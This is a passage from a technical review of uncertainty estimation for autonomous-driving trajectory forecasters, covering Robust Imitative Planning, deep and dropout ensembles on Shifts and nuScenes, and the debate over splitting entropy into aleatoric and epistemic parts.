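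A measured distance between datasets could eventually replace city names as the way to mark novelty. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) represents scenes from 24 datasets as vectors and examines how well the distance between two datasets predicts a forecaster's performance when it is transferred from one to the other. Such a distance would allow degrees of novelty, so a quiet street in Ann Arbor could count as nearly familiar and a roundabout in Moscow as fairly new.

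## Ensembles: Robust Imitative Planning and the first Shifts results

The first methods tested on the Shifts motion data were based on a planner called Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), which Filos, Tigas and colleagues introduced in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). RIP uses disagreement among several networks to detect unfamiliar scenes and to choose cautious paths through them. Malinin and colleagues adapted it for forecasting a year later. With more networks, its uncertainty scores predicted error better, but they hardly distinguished new cities from Moscow.

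### Planning by the most pessimistic network

RIP trains a network to imitate an expert driver. From recordings of the expert, the network learns to assign a log-likelihood, $\log q(y\mid x)$, to any path $y$ through a scene $x$. The value is high when the expert could plausibly have driven that path. The network treats the path as a sequence of positions, each with a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the positions before it, so a left turn and a right turn can both score well. Filos and colleagues trained $K$ such networks, each from different random starting weights and on its own bootstrap sample, a random redraw of the recordings in which some appear several times and others not at all.

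The novelty score for a path is the variance of its log-likelihood across the networks:

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_{k}\left[\log q_k(y\mid x)\right]$$

In a familiar scene, the training data constrains all the networks similarly, so the variance should be low. In an unfamiliar scene, each network extrapolates differently, so the variance should rise. An ambiguous junction does not raise the variance by itself, because if every network gives the left turn the same likelihood, however low, the variance is zero.

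Detecting a strange scene doesn't tell the car what to do in it, so RIP also has a planning rule. The worst-case version judges each path by the network that gives it the lowest score, and picks the path that does best on this basis:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\left[\min_{k}\log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(\mathcal G\mid y)\right]$$

The last term rewards paths that end near the goal $\mathcal G$. A milder version replaces the minimum with the mean. Suppose three networks that have never trained on a roundabout score three paths that reach the same exit (the numbers are invented):

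| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −4 | −60 | −50 | −38 | −60 | 595 |
| Round the wrong way | −8 | −8 | −35 | −17 | −35 | 162 |
| Round the right way | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

A planner with only network 1 would drive over the island. Using the mean score, it would go round the wrong way, because two networks score that path highly, while the worst-case rule picks the right way round. The rule works only if each bad path gets a low score from at least one network. If all three had given the path over the island a score of −4, the car would have taken it, and the variance of that path's scores would have been zero.

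Filos and colleagues tested the rules on CARNOVEL, a set of tasks they built in the CARLA driving simulator. The networks learned from the simulator's autopilot in one town and were then tested on situations absent from their training, such as hills and roundabouts. A trial succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction. The best-case rule in the table is a deliberately optimistic control that uses the highest score any network gives each path.

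| Task | One network | Best case | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 75% | 98% | 88% |
| Busy town | 47% | 51% | 65% | 63% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |

The best-case rule uses several networks, like the other two rules, but did about as badly as one network. The improvement therefore seems to come from how RIP combines the networks, not from having more of them. The choice between the mean and the worst case matters less, since most differences between them are smaller than the standard errors. Even the better of these two rules failed in 58% of the roundabout trials.

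Filos and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could warn of a crash. They collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before impact. RIP's variance was a useful warning signal, but the negative log-likelihood of a single network was not. They then built a version of RIP that hands control to an expert when the variance passes a threshold and learns from the demonstration. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, although they warn that such updates can make a network forget what it learned before.

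### Turning the planner into a forecaster

Malinin and colleagues applied the idea to the paths of other vehicles. They used two kinds of network: a simple behavioural-cloning model, which imitates recorded paths step by step, and a more flexible Deep Imitative Model. They tried one, three and five networks. With five, the procedure for the car waiting at the T-junction runs as follows:

1. Each network generates ten paths for the car, which makes 50.
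2. Every network computes the log-likelihood of every path, including those that the others generated, which makes 250 values.
3. For each path, the procedure combines the five values into one score.
4. It keeps the five paths with the highest scores.
5. It combines those five scores into a single number and reverses the sign, which gives the uncertainty score for the request.
6. A softmax function turns the same five scores into confidences that add up to one.

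If all five paths scored 20 points lower, their confidences would stay the same, but the uncertainty score would rise by 20.

For steps 3 and 5, the researchers compared the mean with the mean minus the standard deviation. In step 3, subtracting the standard deviation penalises paths on which the networks disagree. In step 5, the standard deviation measures only how much the scores of the five surviving paths vary, rather than how much the networks disagree. Neither option reports the variance by itself, which Filos and colleagues had used to detect unfamiliar scenes.

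Caution also has a different effect in forecasting than in planning. A planner can safely drop a path that one network scores very low, because the car then won't drive it, but dropping a path from a forecast doesn't stop the other driver from taking it. If four networks assign a high likelihood to the waiting car turning either way and the fifth assigns almost none to a right turn, the pessimistic score may remove every right turn from the top five.

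Malinin and colleagues also compared two ways of making the networks differ. A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same design that start from different random weights. Dropout switches off a random part of a network on each pass. Developers normally use it only during training, but if they leave it on afterwards, one network gives slightly different outputs each time and can be used like an ensemble. The Shifts "dropout ensembles" combine the two methods, with up to five separately trained networks that each use dropout. The reasoning was that separate training produces quite different solutions, while dropout adds small variations to each.

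### Better at finding errors, near chance at finding new cities

Forecasts were worse in the new cities, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, than in Moscow. For a single behavioural-cloning network, mean cNLL on the evaluation set rose from 60.2 on in-distribution scenes to 98.8 on shifted ones. Weighted ADE rose less, from 1.10 to 1.41 metres, because it does not square the distances. Malinin and colleagues expected ensembles to help with such shifts because each network learns different accidental patterns, and combining the networks cancels some of the effect. An ensemble of five networks did reduce cNLL, to 57.8 and 95.0, but the improvement was about 4% in both cases, no larger on shifted scenes.

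Going from one network to five reduced R-AUC on weighted ADE by 12%, from 0.293 to 0.258. Random uncertainty scores would have given about 0.54 with the five-network forecasts, so the actual scores were clearly informative about error. More than half of the reduction came from better forecasts, since weighted ADE itself fell by 7%. On cNLL, R-AUC fell by 18% while cNLL itself fell by only 4%, so most of that gain came from better ranking.

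AUROC did not benefit. The table gives the main evaluation results for behavioural cloning, with cNLL averaged over all scenes:

| Variant | Mean cNLL | R-AUC on cNLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 67.9 | 12.9 | 52.8% |
| Deep ensemble of five, mean | 65.2 | 10.6 | 52.1% |
| Deep ensemble of five, mean minus standard deviation | 64.6 | 10.9 | 51.4% |
| One network with dropout | 62.5 | 10.2 | 53.7% |
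| Dropout ensemble of five, mean | 64.2 | 10.4 | 53.2% |
| Dropout ensemble of five, mean minus standard deviation | 63.8 | 9.6 | 54.5% |

Without dropout, a single network had the highest AUROC, 52.8%, even though it cannot measure disagreement between networks. Dropout raised the maximum to 54.5%. On the development set, whose shifted scenes come from other cities, the five-network deep ensemble scored 49.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Subtracting the standard deviation helped the dropout ensembles and hurt the deep ones. The published results have no error bars, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

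Using more networks did not always help with errors either. With one network, the Deep Imitative Model had the lower cNLL, 55.6, but a worse R-AUC, 14.3. Its R-AUC rose to 15.2 with five networks.

One behavioural-cloning network with dropout matched five without it on R-AUC, which is surprisingly good for a method that trains only one network. Later results are less favourable to dropout. Distelzweig and colleagues compared deep ensembles of three trained networks with dropout ensembles of three samples from one network. On unaltered scenes, total uncertainty correlated with error at 0.27 to 0.39 for the deep ensembles and 0.21 to 0.37 for the dropout ones. In *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023), Shao, Xu and colleagues found that dropout made the forecasts less accurate. At a junction in Tianjin, the average error was 0.48 metres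 with dropout, about 0.40 for a single ordinary network and 0.39 for five. They suspected that the changes dropout required in training were the cause, so its value probably depends on the network and the settings.

### How ordinary ambiguity hides a new city

The uncertainty score on Shifts is essentially a negative average log-likelihood, and that mixes both kinds of uncertainty. If one ignores the selection of the top five paths and draws paths equally from all the networks, its expected value splits exactly into two parts:

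$$-\frac1K\sum_{k}\mathbb E\left[\log q_k(y)\right]=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{j}H(q_j)}_{\text{average spread}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j,k}\mathrm{KL}(q_j\,\Vert\,q_k)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The first part is the average entropy of the individual forecasts, which is the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, averaged over all pairs of networks. It is zero when the networks agree, and it can't be computed from a single network.

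The first part can be very large. A path has 25 positions with two coordinates each, so doubling the spread of every coordinate lowers the log-likelihood of a typical path by $50\ln 2$, or about 35. An even choice between left and right lowers it by only $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Ordinary doubt about how fast a Moscow driver will pull away can therefore outweigh substantial disagreement about a car in Ann Arbor.

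For example, suppose two networks both give the likely paths of the waiting car a log-likelihood of −45, while for the towed pickup one gives −10 and the other −50. Using the mean alone, the uncertainty is 45 for the waiting car and 30 for the pickup, so the familiar scene is rated more uncertain. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean log-likelihood changes the uncertainties to 45 and 50, which puts the pickup slightly higher. The variance is 0 for the waiting car and 400 for the pickup.

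Malinin and colleagues also suspected that aleatoric uncertainty caused the low AUROC, and they proposed looking for a separate novelty measure in the distribution of log-likelihoods. Their weather results support this suspicion, since disagreement scores detected shifted data much better than total uncertainty did. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) gives another supporting example, from laser-scanner images. A deep ensemble's total entropy was high along the familiar but blurry border between pavement and vegetation, and the ensemble missed an unfamiliar placard.

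A second reason is that even a score that predicted forecast error perfectly would barely separate the cities. Its AUROC would be about 56% for the single network here, by the same rough calculation that gave 54% for Wiederer and colleagues' forecaster, so 52% to 54% is unsurprising.

The Shifts baseline is therefore weak evidence on whether disagreement can detect new cities, because nobody scored the variance alone in those experiments. De Vita and colleagues compared their 71.0% with the 52.8% and 52.1% from 2021, which came from one network and an average likelihood. The original variance score or mutual information would be a fairer comparison, though the variance predicted error poorly when Distelzweig and colleagues tested it on nuScenes, another public driving dataset.

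### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement can only reveal errors that the networks do not share. Suppose each network's error averages zero with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{squared error of the average}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right),\qquad \text{variance between networks}=\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

When the networks' errors are independent ($\rho=0$), averaging five networks cuts the squared error by 80%, and their disagreement reflects the full size of a single network's squared error. When the errors are correlated at $\rho=0.9$, averaging cuts the squared error by only 8%, and the disagreement reflects only a tenth of a single network's squared error. Adding more networks does not remove the error they share.

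The correlation is probably high, because the networks in a deep ensemble usually train on the same recordings. Bootstrap samples differ only in which of those recordings they repeat or leave out. If a town has no roundabouts, no bootstrap sample of its recordings will contain one. All the networks may then learn, for instance, that a car in the middle of the road always goes straight on at a junction.

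A study of several junctions by Shao and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much error the networks in an ensemble share. They trained ensembles of five networks at other junctions, tested them in Tianjin, and compared their errors with those of networks trained in Tianjin. Both were tested on the same drivers, so the added error came from what the networks had not learned. In the worst case, a single network's error rose by 265% (1.07 metres) and the ensemble's by 221% (0.86 metres). Assuming both figures refer to the same training junction, averaging five networks removed only about a fifth of the added error. It would have removed more than half if the networks' errors had been independent.

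Making the networks less alike seems to help. When Distelzweig and colleagues altered recorded scenes, an ensemble of three different architectures lost less accuracy than the single models in every comparison, while ensembles of one architecture did so in most. This evidence is indirect because the comparisons measured accuracy, not how often the members made the same mistake. Using different architectures also can't make up for training data that lacks a situation such as a roundabout.

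### Speed drives disagreement more than traffic does

Shao and colleagues also examined which scene features went with high disagreement. Their ensemble produced five paths for each road user, and they measured epistemic uncertainty by the spread of the predicted positions. The road user's own speed and acceleration had the strongest influence. The number of surrounding road users, their closeness and their likely conflicts had little influence, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. Uncertainty was also higher for vehicles that ran a red or yellow light, and for those inside or just before the junction, where drivers have the most options.

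Faster cars get higher uncertainty scores partly because the same percentage disagreement about speed puts the networks' predictions further apart. If two networks differ by 5% on a car's speed, their predicted positions after three seconds are 2.3 metres apart for a car doing 15 metres a second, but 0.3 metres apart for one doing 2. A fast car on a familiar road can therefore get a higher score than a slow one in a situation absent from the training data. U-turns, which the researchers treated as a corner case, had small errors and low uncertainty, probably because drivers make them slowly. A planner that used this spread as a novelty score would need to correct for speed first.

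The same ensembles were more uncertain at unfamiliar junctions when the error rose, which is more encouraging than the Shifts AUROC. But typical speeds also differed between the junctions, so faster traffic may explain some of the increase. The weak influence of surrounding traffic may also be specific to the one forecasting model used, which might make little use of the positions of surrounding traffic.

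In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Shao, Xu and colleagues used an ensemble of five models to classify each road user's next manoeuvre as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopping. Total entropy was among the best scores for finding misclassified manoeuvres. Mutual information, the part of total entropy that comes from disagreement between the models, responded to new scenes but was weaker alone at finding mistakes. The weather data showed the same pattern, which suggests reporting both scores for an ensemble.

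### The cost of five networks

An ensemble of five needs about five times the computation and memory of one network. On Shifts, each network also scores the paths from all five. For an average scene, with 14.5 vehicles to forecast, the ensemble generates 725 paths and computes 3,625 log-likelihoods. A car that updated its forecasts with every frame would have a fifth of a second to do this. The networks can run in parallel, but that takes more hardware. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) describes running several models as prohibitive in real time, and Distelzweig and colleagues say it may be prohibitive for trajectory prediction.

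Some developers accept the extra computation that an ensemble needs. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, used a deep ensemble to forecast motorway traffic and predicted paths more accurately than with their original single model. Other developers reduce the computation by having the members share all but the last layer of a network, or by training one network to reproduce the ensemble's output, which is called distillation. BatchEnsemble gives the members shared weights with a small adjustment for each, but its uncertainty estimates are slightly worse, according to Shao and colleagues.

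*ATOM-CBF* (2025), a paper on safe robot control, describes SCOD, a method that estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. It adds an uncertainty score to a single trained network by measuring how sharply the training loss curves around the learned weights. In earlier tests, SCOD often detected unfamiliar inputs as well as or better than a deep ensemble, with a favourable trade-off between accuracy and running time.

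## Splitting an ensemble's entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts

The ensemble score on Shifts mixed ordinary doubt about what drivers will do with disagreement between the networks, and the doubt could easily outweigh the disagreement. Distelzweig and colleagues calculate the two separately. They extend the entropy split from a choice between two turns to positions on a map:

$$\underbrace{H(y\mid x)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(y\mid x,W_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;W\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

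Here $y$ is the road user's future position, $x$ is the scene, and $W_m$ are the weights of ensemble member $m$. As in the earlier example with two members, the total is the entropy of the averaged forecast, the aleatoric part is the members' average entropy, and the epistemic part is the mutual information, which reflects how much the members disagree.

Distelzweig and colleagues name one earlier method that estimates epistemic uncertainty for trajectories in a principled way, from *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (2022). The method detected unfamiliar scenes better than ensembles of five and ten networks but forecast less accurately. It also requires a network that ranks a fixed list of paths, while most current forecasters generate their own.

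### Estimating entropy from sampled endpoints

No exact formula exists for the entropy of a Gaussian mixture, so Distelzweig and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. They fit a Gaussian mixture to the final positions of each member's predicted paths. If a member already outputs a mixture, they use that one.
2. They draw the same number of endpoints, $S$, from each member's mixture.
3. For the aleatoric part, they take the log density of each endpoint under the member that produced it, average these values, and reverse the sign.
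4. For the total, they pool the endpoints and do the same with the density under the average of all the mixtures, $\bar p$.
5. They subtract the aleatoric part from the total to get the epistemic part.

If steps 3 and 4 use the same endpoints, the subtraction simplifies to

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\frac{p_m(y_{m,s})}{\bar p(y_{m,s})}$$

Each term compares how likely an endpoint is under its own member with how likely it is under the pool. When all members make the same forecast, the ratio of the two is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The ratio can never exceed $M$, because the member itself makes up $1/M$ of the pool. An ensemble of three therefore cannot have an epistemic uncertainty above $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) gives the same upper limit for classifiers.

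The ceiling matters because the aleatoric part has none. The table shows what the formulas give for three members that each predict one round bell curve:

| Members' predicted endpoints | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place, spread of 1 m | 2.84 | 2.84 | 0 |
| 20 m apart, spread of 1 m | 3.94 | 2.84 | 1.10 |
| 40 m apart, spread of 1 m | 3.94 | 2.84 | 1.10 |
| Same place, spread of 2 m | 4.22 | 4.22 | 0 |

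Doubling the spread raises total entropy more than complete disagreement between the networks does. A planner that used total entropy would therefore rank a slightly hesitant driver as more uncertain than a car that three networks predict will end up in three different places. The epistemic column separates those two cases, but it cannot distinguish a disagreement of 20 metres from one of 40.

Using only the endpoints keeps the problem to two dimensions, where sampling works well, but two members then count as agreeing if they predict the same endpoint with different speeds along the way. When a forecaster outputs paths without a spread, the width of each bell curve comes from the fitting procedure, so the aleatoric figure depends partly on that procedure. Li and colleagues, in their study of how predictable traffic is, avoid the fitting by having each network predict a probability for every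 cell of a grid laid over the road. The entropy is then a sum over cells.

### How well the parts predict error

Distelzweig and colleagues tested the split on nuScenes with three published forecasters, LaPred, LAformer and PGP. Every ensemble had three members. One ensemble combined a network of each type, and the others used either three trained copies of one type or three dropout samples from one network. The researchers then measured how strongly each kind of uncertainty correlated with the forecast error, defined as the minimum ADE over five predicted paths.

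| Forecaster | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Variance score from Robust Imitative Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ensemble | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Three LAformer networks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Three PGP networks | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Three LaPred networks | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| One PGP network | 0.27 | 0.27 | none | none |

The entropy-based epistemic score did much better than the variance score, which measures how much the members' log-likelihoods for a path differ. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the variance score being a heuristic. A more specific reason may be that log-likelihoods have no lower limit, so one member that gives a path a very low density can produce a huge variance even when the forecast is fine.

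Total entropy usually has the highest correlation with error, which Distelzweig and colleagues take as a sign that the two parts complement each other. But the gain is small. For the mixed ensemble, adding the epistemic part raises the correlation from 0.36 to 0.38, and even 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in error. Most of the ensemble's advantage over a single network comes from averaging the members' entropies, since the aleatoric part alone reaches 0.36 and the best single network reaches 0.27. The exception is LaPred, where a single network's entropy had a correlation of only 0.15 with its error, and disagreement between three networks was more informative than their average entropy.

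The choice of error measure probably lowers all these figures. If a forecast for the waiting car at the T-junction includes an accurate left turn and an accurate right turn, its entropy is high but its minimum ADE is low whichever way the car goes. A measure that accounts for the modes' probabilities would give that scene a large error, and the uncertainty would match the error better.

### What corrupted scenes show about novelty

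To create unfamiliar scenes, Distelzweig and colleagues altered the inputs in four ways. They reversed the target vehicle's past track, shuffled its past positions, set half of every vehicle's history to zero (a "blackout"), or deleted three quarters of the lanes at random. They also combined some of these alterations. Forecast errors rose in every altered dataset, and the correlation between total uncertainty and error fell in most of them, so total uncertainty became a less reliable indicator of error in the scenes where errors were larger. The epistemic score still correlated more strongly with error than the variance score did in 41 of 42 comparisons.

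The mixed ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was the best of the three measures at separating altered scenes from original ones. For every alteration except the blackout, its median was above the upper quartile for the original scenes. An alarm set at that quartile would catch more than half of these altered scenes but also go off in a quarter of the ordinary ones. This separation is clear enough for research, but the false alarm rate is far too high for triggering a human takeover. For the blackout, the median was above the original scenes' median but not their upper quartile. One possible reason is that road users who have just come into view also have short histories, so the networks may have learned to cope with missing history.

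Aleatoric uncertainty also rose in every altered dataset, and some of this increase is correct. Deleting lanes or half of the history removes information that would have narrowed down the car's path, so even a perfect forecaster would be less certain. Reversing a track removes no information, since one could reverse it again, so an increase there is harder to justify. It more likely shows that networks also give broad forecasts when inputs are unlike their training data.

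These alterations resemble perception faults, so they reasonably test whether a forecaster's uncertainty reacts to such faults. They are weaker evidence about new cities or unusual vehicles, because corrupting a scene makes the inputs wrong without changing how the driver behaves. In a new city, the inputs may be accurate and the drivers may behave differently. Some corruptions are also easy to detect without a forecaster. A car with shuffled positions appears to jump back and forth, which a simple limit on acceleration would catch, and Yandex removed scenes with impossible movements of this kind from Shifts. The towed pickup in Phoenix moved smoothly and in a physically plausible way. Three networks trained on ordinary traffic might all have made the same wrong forecast for it, with an epistemic uncertainty near zero.

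### Splitting variance on the motorway

A simpler split uses variance and needs no density estimates. Chugh and Dorn used it to study motorway traffic recorded by drone at six places in Germany. Their forecaster uses three seconds of movement and no map. It predicts a vehicle's acceleration and rate of turning over the next five seconds, with a spread for each, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts these into positions. Each of five networks samples 16 paths. In the dropout version, one network runs 20 times and samples 16 paths each time.

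The law of total covariance divides the scatter of the positions at each time step:

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\Sigma_m}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^{\top}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the scatter of each network's paths, $\Sigma_m$, averaged over the networks. The epistemic part is the scatter of the networks' mean positions $\mu_m$ around the overall mean $\bar\mu$. Adding the variances along and across the road gives one number in square metres.

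| | One ordinary network | Five networks | One network with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error (ADE) | 0.56 m | 0.44 m | 0.54 m |
| Correlation of uncertainty with error | none | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Mean uncertainty | none | 0.75 m² | 1.32 m² |
| True positions inside the 95% region | none | 62.0% | 67.5% |

The correlations are close to those on nuScenes, although the data and the error measures differ. Dropout gave 76% more variance than the five networks did, but it ranked the forecasts by error no better. Both versions were badly overconfident, because regions that should have contained 95% of the true positions contained only about two thirds. Chugh and Dorn then widened the regions with a separate calibration step until they contained slightly more than 95%. (Their description of the calibration plot has both methods close to the ideal near that level even before the correction, which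 is hard to reconcile with 62% and 67.5%.)

Aleatoric uncertainty made up a significant share of the total in both versions. In a side experiment without it, regions based only on disagreement between networks contained 25.2% of the true positions for five networks of identical design and 42.4% for five slightly different ones. Varying the design helped, although Chugh and Dorn note that some of the varied networks were also larger. They did not test the forecaster on unfamiliar traffic, so their results do not show whether the epistemic part detects novelty.

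### Why variance misleads when there are several futures

On a motorway, most vehicles keep to their lane or drift gradually into the next one, so a single bell curve describes their likely positions fairly well. It would poorly describe the car waiting at the T-junction. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) point out in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* that two ensemble members can predict the same mean and variance but completely different modes.

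Suppose one network predicts that the car will end up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right, with 50% probability each and a standard deviation of 1 metre around each position. A second network predicts one broad bell curve centred straight ahead, with the same overall variance of 101 square metres. The means are equal, so the epistemic variance is zero even though the networks disagree. Their mutual information does reflect the disagreement, at about 0.6 bits out of a maximum of 1 bit for two networks.

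The aleatoric variance has the same limitation. It is 101 square metres for both forecasts, even though the first gives almost no probability to the area straight ahead and the second makes that area the most likely. Entropy is lower for the first forecast, as it should be, because its two narrow regions cover less road than the second's single wide one.

Variance does have one advantage for a planner. It keeps growing as the predicted positions move apart, so it gives a rough idea of how many metres separate them. Three networks that place a car 40 metres apart have four times the epistemic variance of three that place it 20 metres apart. The mutual information is 1.10 in both cases, so it shows that the members disagree but not by how many metres.

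Guilhoto and colleagues also offer a score that needs no sampling. For ensembles of Gaussian mixtures, they subtract a known upper bound on the members' entropies from a known lower bound on the entropy of the pooled forecast. This gives a closed formula that never exceeds the true mutual information. On three test problems with several possible outcomes, choosing training data with this score matched or beat every alternative they tried. None of the problems involved traffic, and the score could be unreliable for winner-take-all forecasters because the upper bound is accurate only when a member's modes hardly overlap. If a member splits one manoeuvre into five equal and identical copies, the bound overstates its entropy by $\ln 5$, or 1.61, which is more than the largest possible epistemic uncertainty of a three-member ensemble. A scene with many near-copies could therefore score far below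 one with the same disagreement between members but well-separated modes.

### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) dispute the assumption made so far that mutual information is the right quantity to estimate. Suppose a large ensemble has no information about how often drivers turn left at a junction, and its members' probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The formulas give 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, although one would expect nearly all of the uncertainty to be epistemic.

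The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the members give left a probability of 100% and the other half give it 0%. These predictions exclude every junction where some drivers turn left and others don't, so the ensemble represents more knowledge than one with evenly spread predictions. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance.

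The figure of 0.28 bits still correctly measures a narrower quantity, the average drop in the evenly spread ensemble's uncertainty about the next car if the true frequency of left turns were known. That uncertainty would fall only from 1 bit to 0.72, because most frequencies leave plenty of doubt about a single driver. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* likewise interprets mutual information as an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited new data would remove. It also shows that the estimate can be very inaccurate, even in simple problems that can be calculated exactly, because a model with little data is bad at simulating the data it has yet to see.

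Another objection concerns consistency. If the members' probabilities for a left turn are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.04 bits. If they are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, it is 0.07 bits, although the range is equally wide. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) therefore uses the variance of the members' probabilities for each outcome, which is the same in both cases. This does not answer the complaint about ignorance, since that variance is also three times as large for the two opposed camps as for the even spread. (Wimmer and colleagues further argue that mutual information can fall when beliefs spread out around an unchanged average. That objection fails, because the entropy curve bends downwards everywhere, so spreading the beliefs can only lower the average entropy.)

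Their most practical criticism is that the aleatoric estimate depends on what the members have learned, because it averages over their current predictions. In tests with image classifiers, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four cases as the training set grew, even though the images became no less ambiguous. Wimmer and colleagues also trained classifiers on pictures of rectangles and showed them irregular polygons. Both kinds of uncertainty rose with a deep ensemble, while almost all of the increase was epistemic with a Laplace approximation, which derives a range of plausible weights from a single trained network. The split therefore differed between methods on the same polygons. The rise in aleatoric uncertainty on corrupted nuScenes scenes may have a similar cause.

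Researchers also disagree about whether more data removes the mutual information. Guilhoto and colleagues prove that it approaches zero as the training set grows, provided the model can represent the truth and its parameters converge to the correct values. The T-junction with the unmarked one-way street does not meet the second condition, and Young proves that in cases like this, additional familiar data can increase the epistemic term.

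### How far apart the two estimates stay

A split is useful only if its two parts respond to different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this for 12 methods that produce a range of predictions, including deep ensembles and dropout. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods.

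Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that the entropy of an ordinary network had a correlation of only 0.15 with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. So the high correlations come from the formulas, not the photographs. The distance score had an unfair advantage at detecting unfamiliar images, because the researchers had tuned it on the same kind and strength of distortion used in the test. It lost its lead when they made the distortion stronger.

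The nuScenes results suggest that the two parts are less entangled for trajectories. In the mixed ensemble, one of the aleatoric and epistemic estimates has a correlation with error of 0.28 and the other 0.36, while their sum has a correlation of 0.38. If the two estimates rose and fell together, the sum's correlation would lie between the separate values. A value of 0.38 is possible only if the correlation between the estimates is at most about 0.5, or 0.6 after allowing for rounding. This calculation is indirect and covers only one ensemble, and the same reasoning gives no such limit for the LaPred ensemble. It also uses ordinary correlation, which a few extreme scenes can influence, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues compared ranks.

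One cause of entanglement in classifiers is arithmetic. Suppose three members choose between left and right. If each gives left a probability of 0% or 100%, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 when they agree and 0.92 bits when one differs. Any epistemic value in between requires at least one member to be unsure, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. If two members give left 100% and the third gives it 90%, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.16 bits and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.05 bits. Christensen and colleagues show that with $N$ members the two parts constrain each other whenever the aleatoric part is below $1/N$ bits, and that for highly confident members the aleatoric part must be larger.

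This affects large networks most, because they tend to be confident. In experiments by Christensen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% for the largest networks, and the aleatoric estimate was often better than the epistemic one at detecting classes missing from the training data. Adding members increased the epistemic share and improved detection, but it did not clearly make the two estimates more distinct. Small ensembles also underestimate epistemic uncertainty on average. The limit of $1/N$ bits does not apply directly to positions on a map, but an ensemble as small as three members presumably still tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty there.

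### Why an imperfect split can still be useful

The strongest case for keeping mutual information is its use in choosing training data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* compares it with total entropy as a way to pick which examples to label next. Total entropy was often the better estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear, but the models improved faster when examples were picked using mutual information. The suggested explanation is that mutual information tracks how much the next example will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is what matters when labelling data in small batches. Picking by total entropy would keep selecting cars at T-junctions with no indicator on, from which a well-trained forecaster has little left to learn.

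*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defends mutual information in a similar way. It accepts that the measure has drawbacks and that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be cleanly separated, but uses the measure because it has worked for choosing data, detecting unfamiliar inputs and finding misclassifications. By contrast, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites a 2025 finding that existing epistemic estimators become nearly random when aleatoric uncertainty is non-trivial. Traffic has plenty of aleatoric uncertainty, so this finding fits the weak results on Shifts better than the clear results on corrupted nuScenes scenes.

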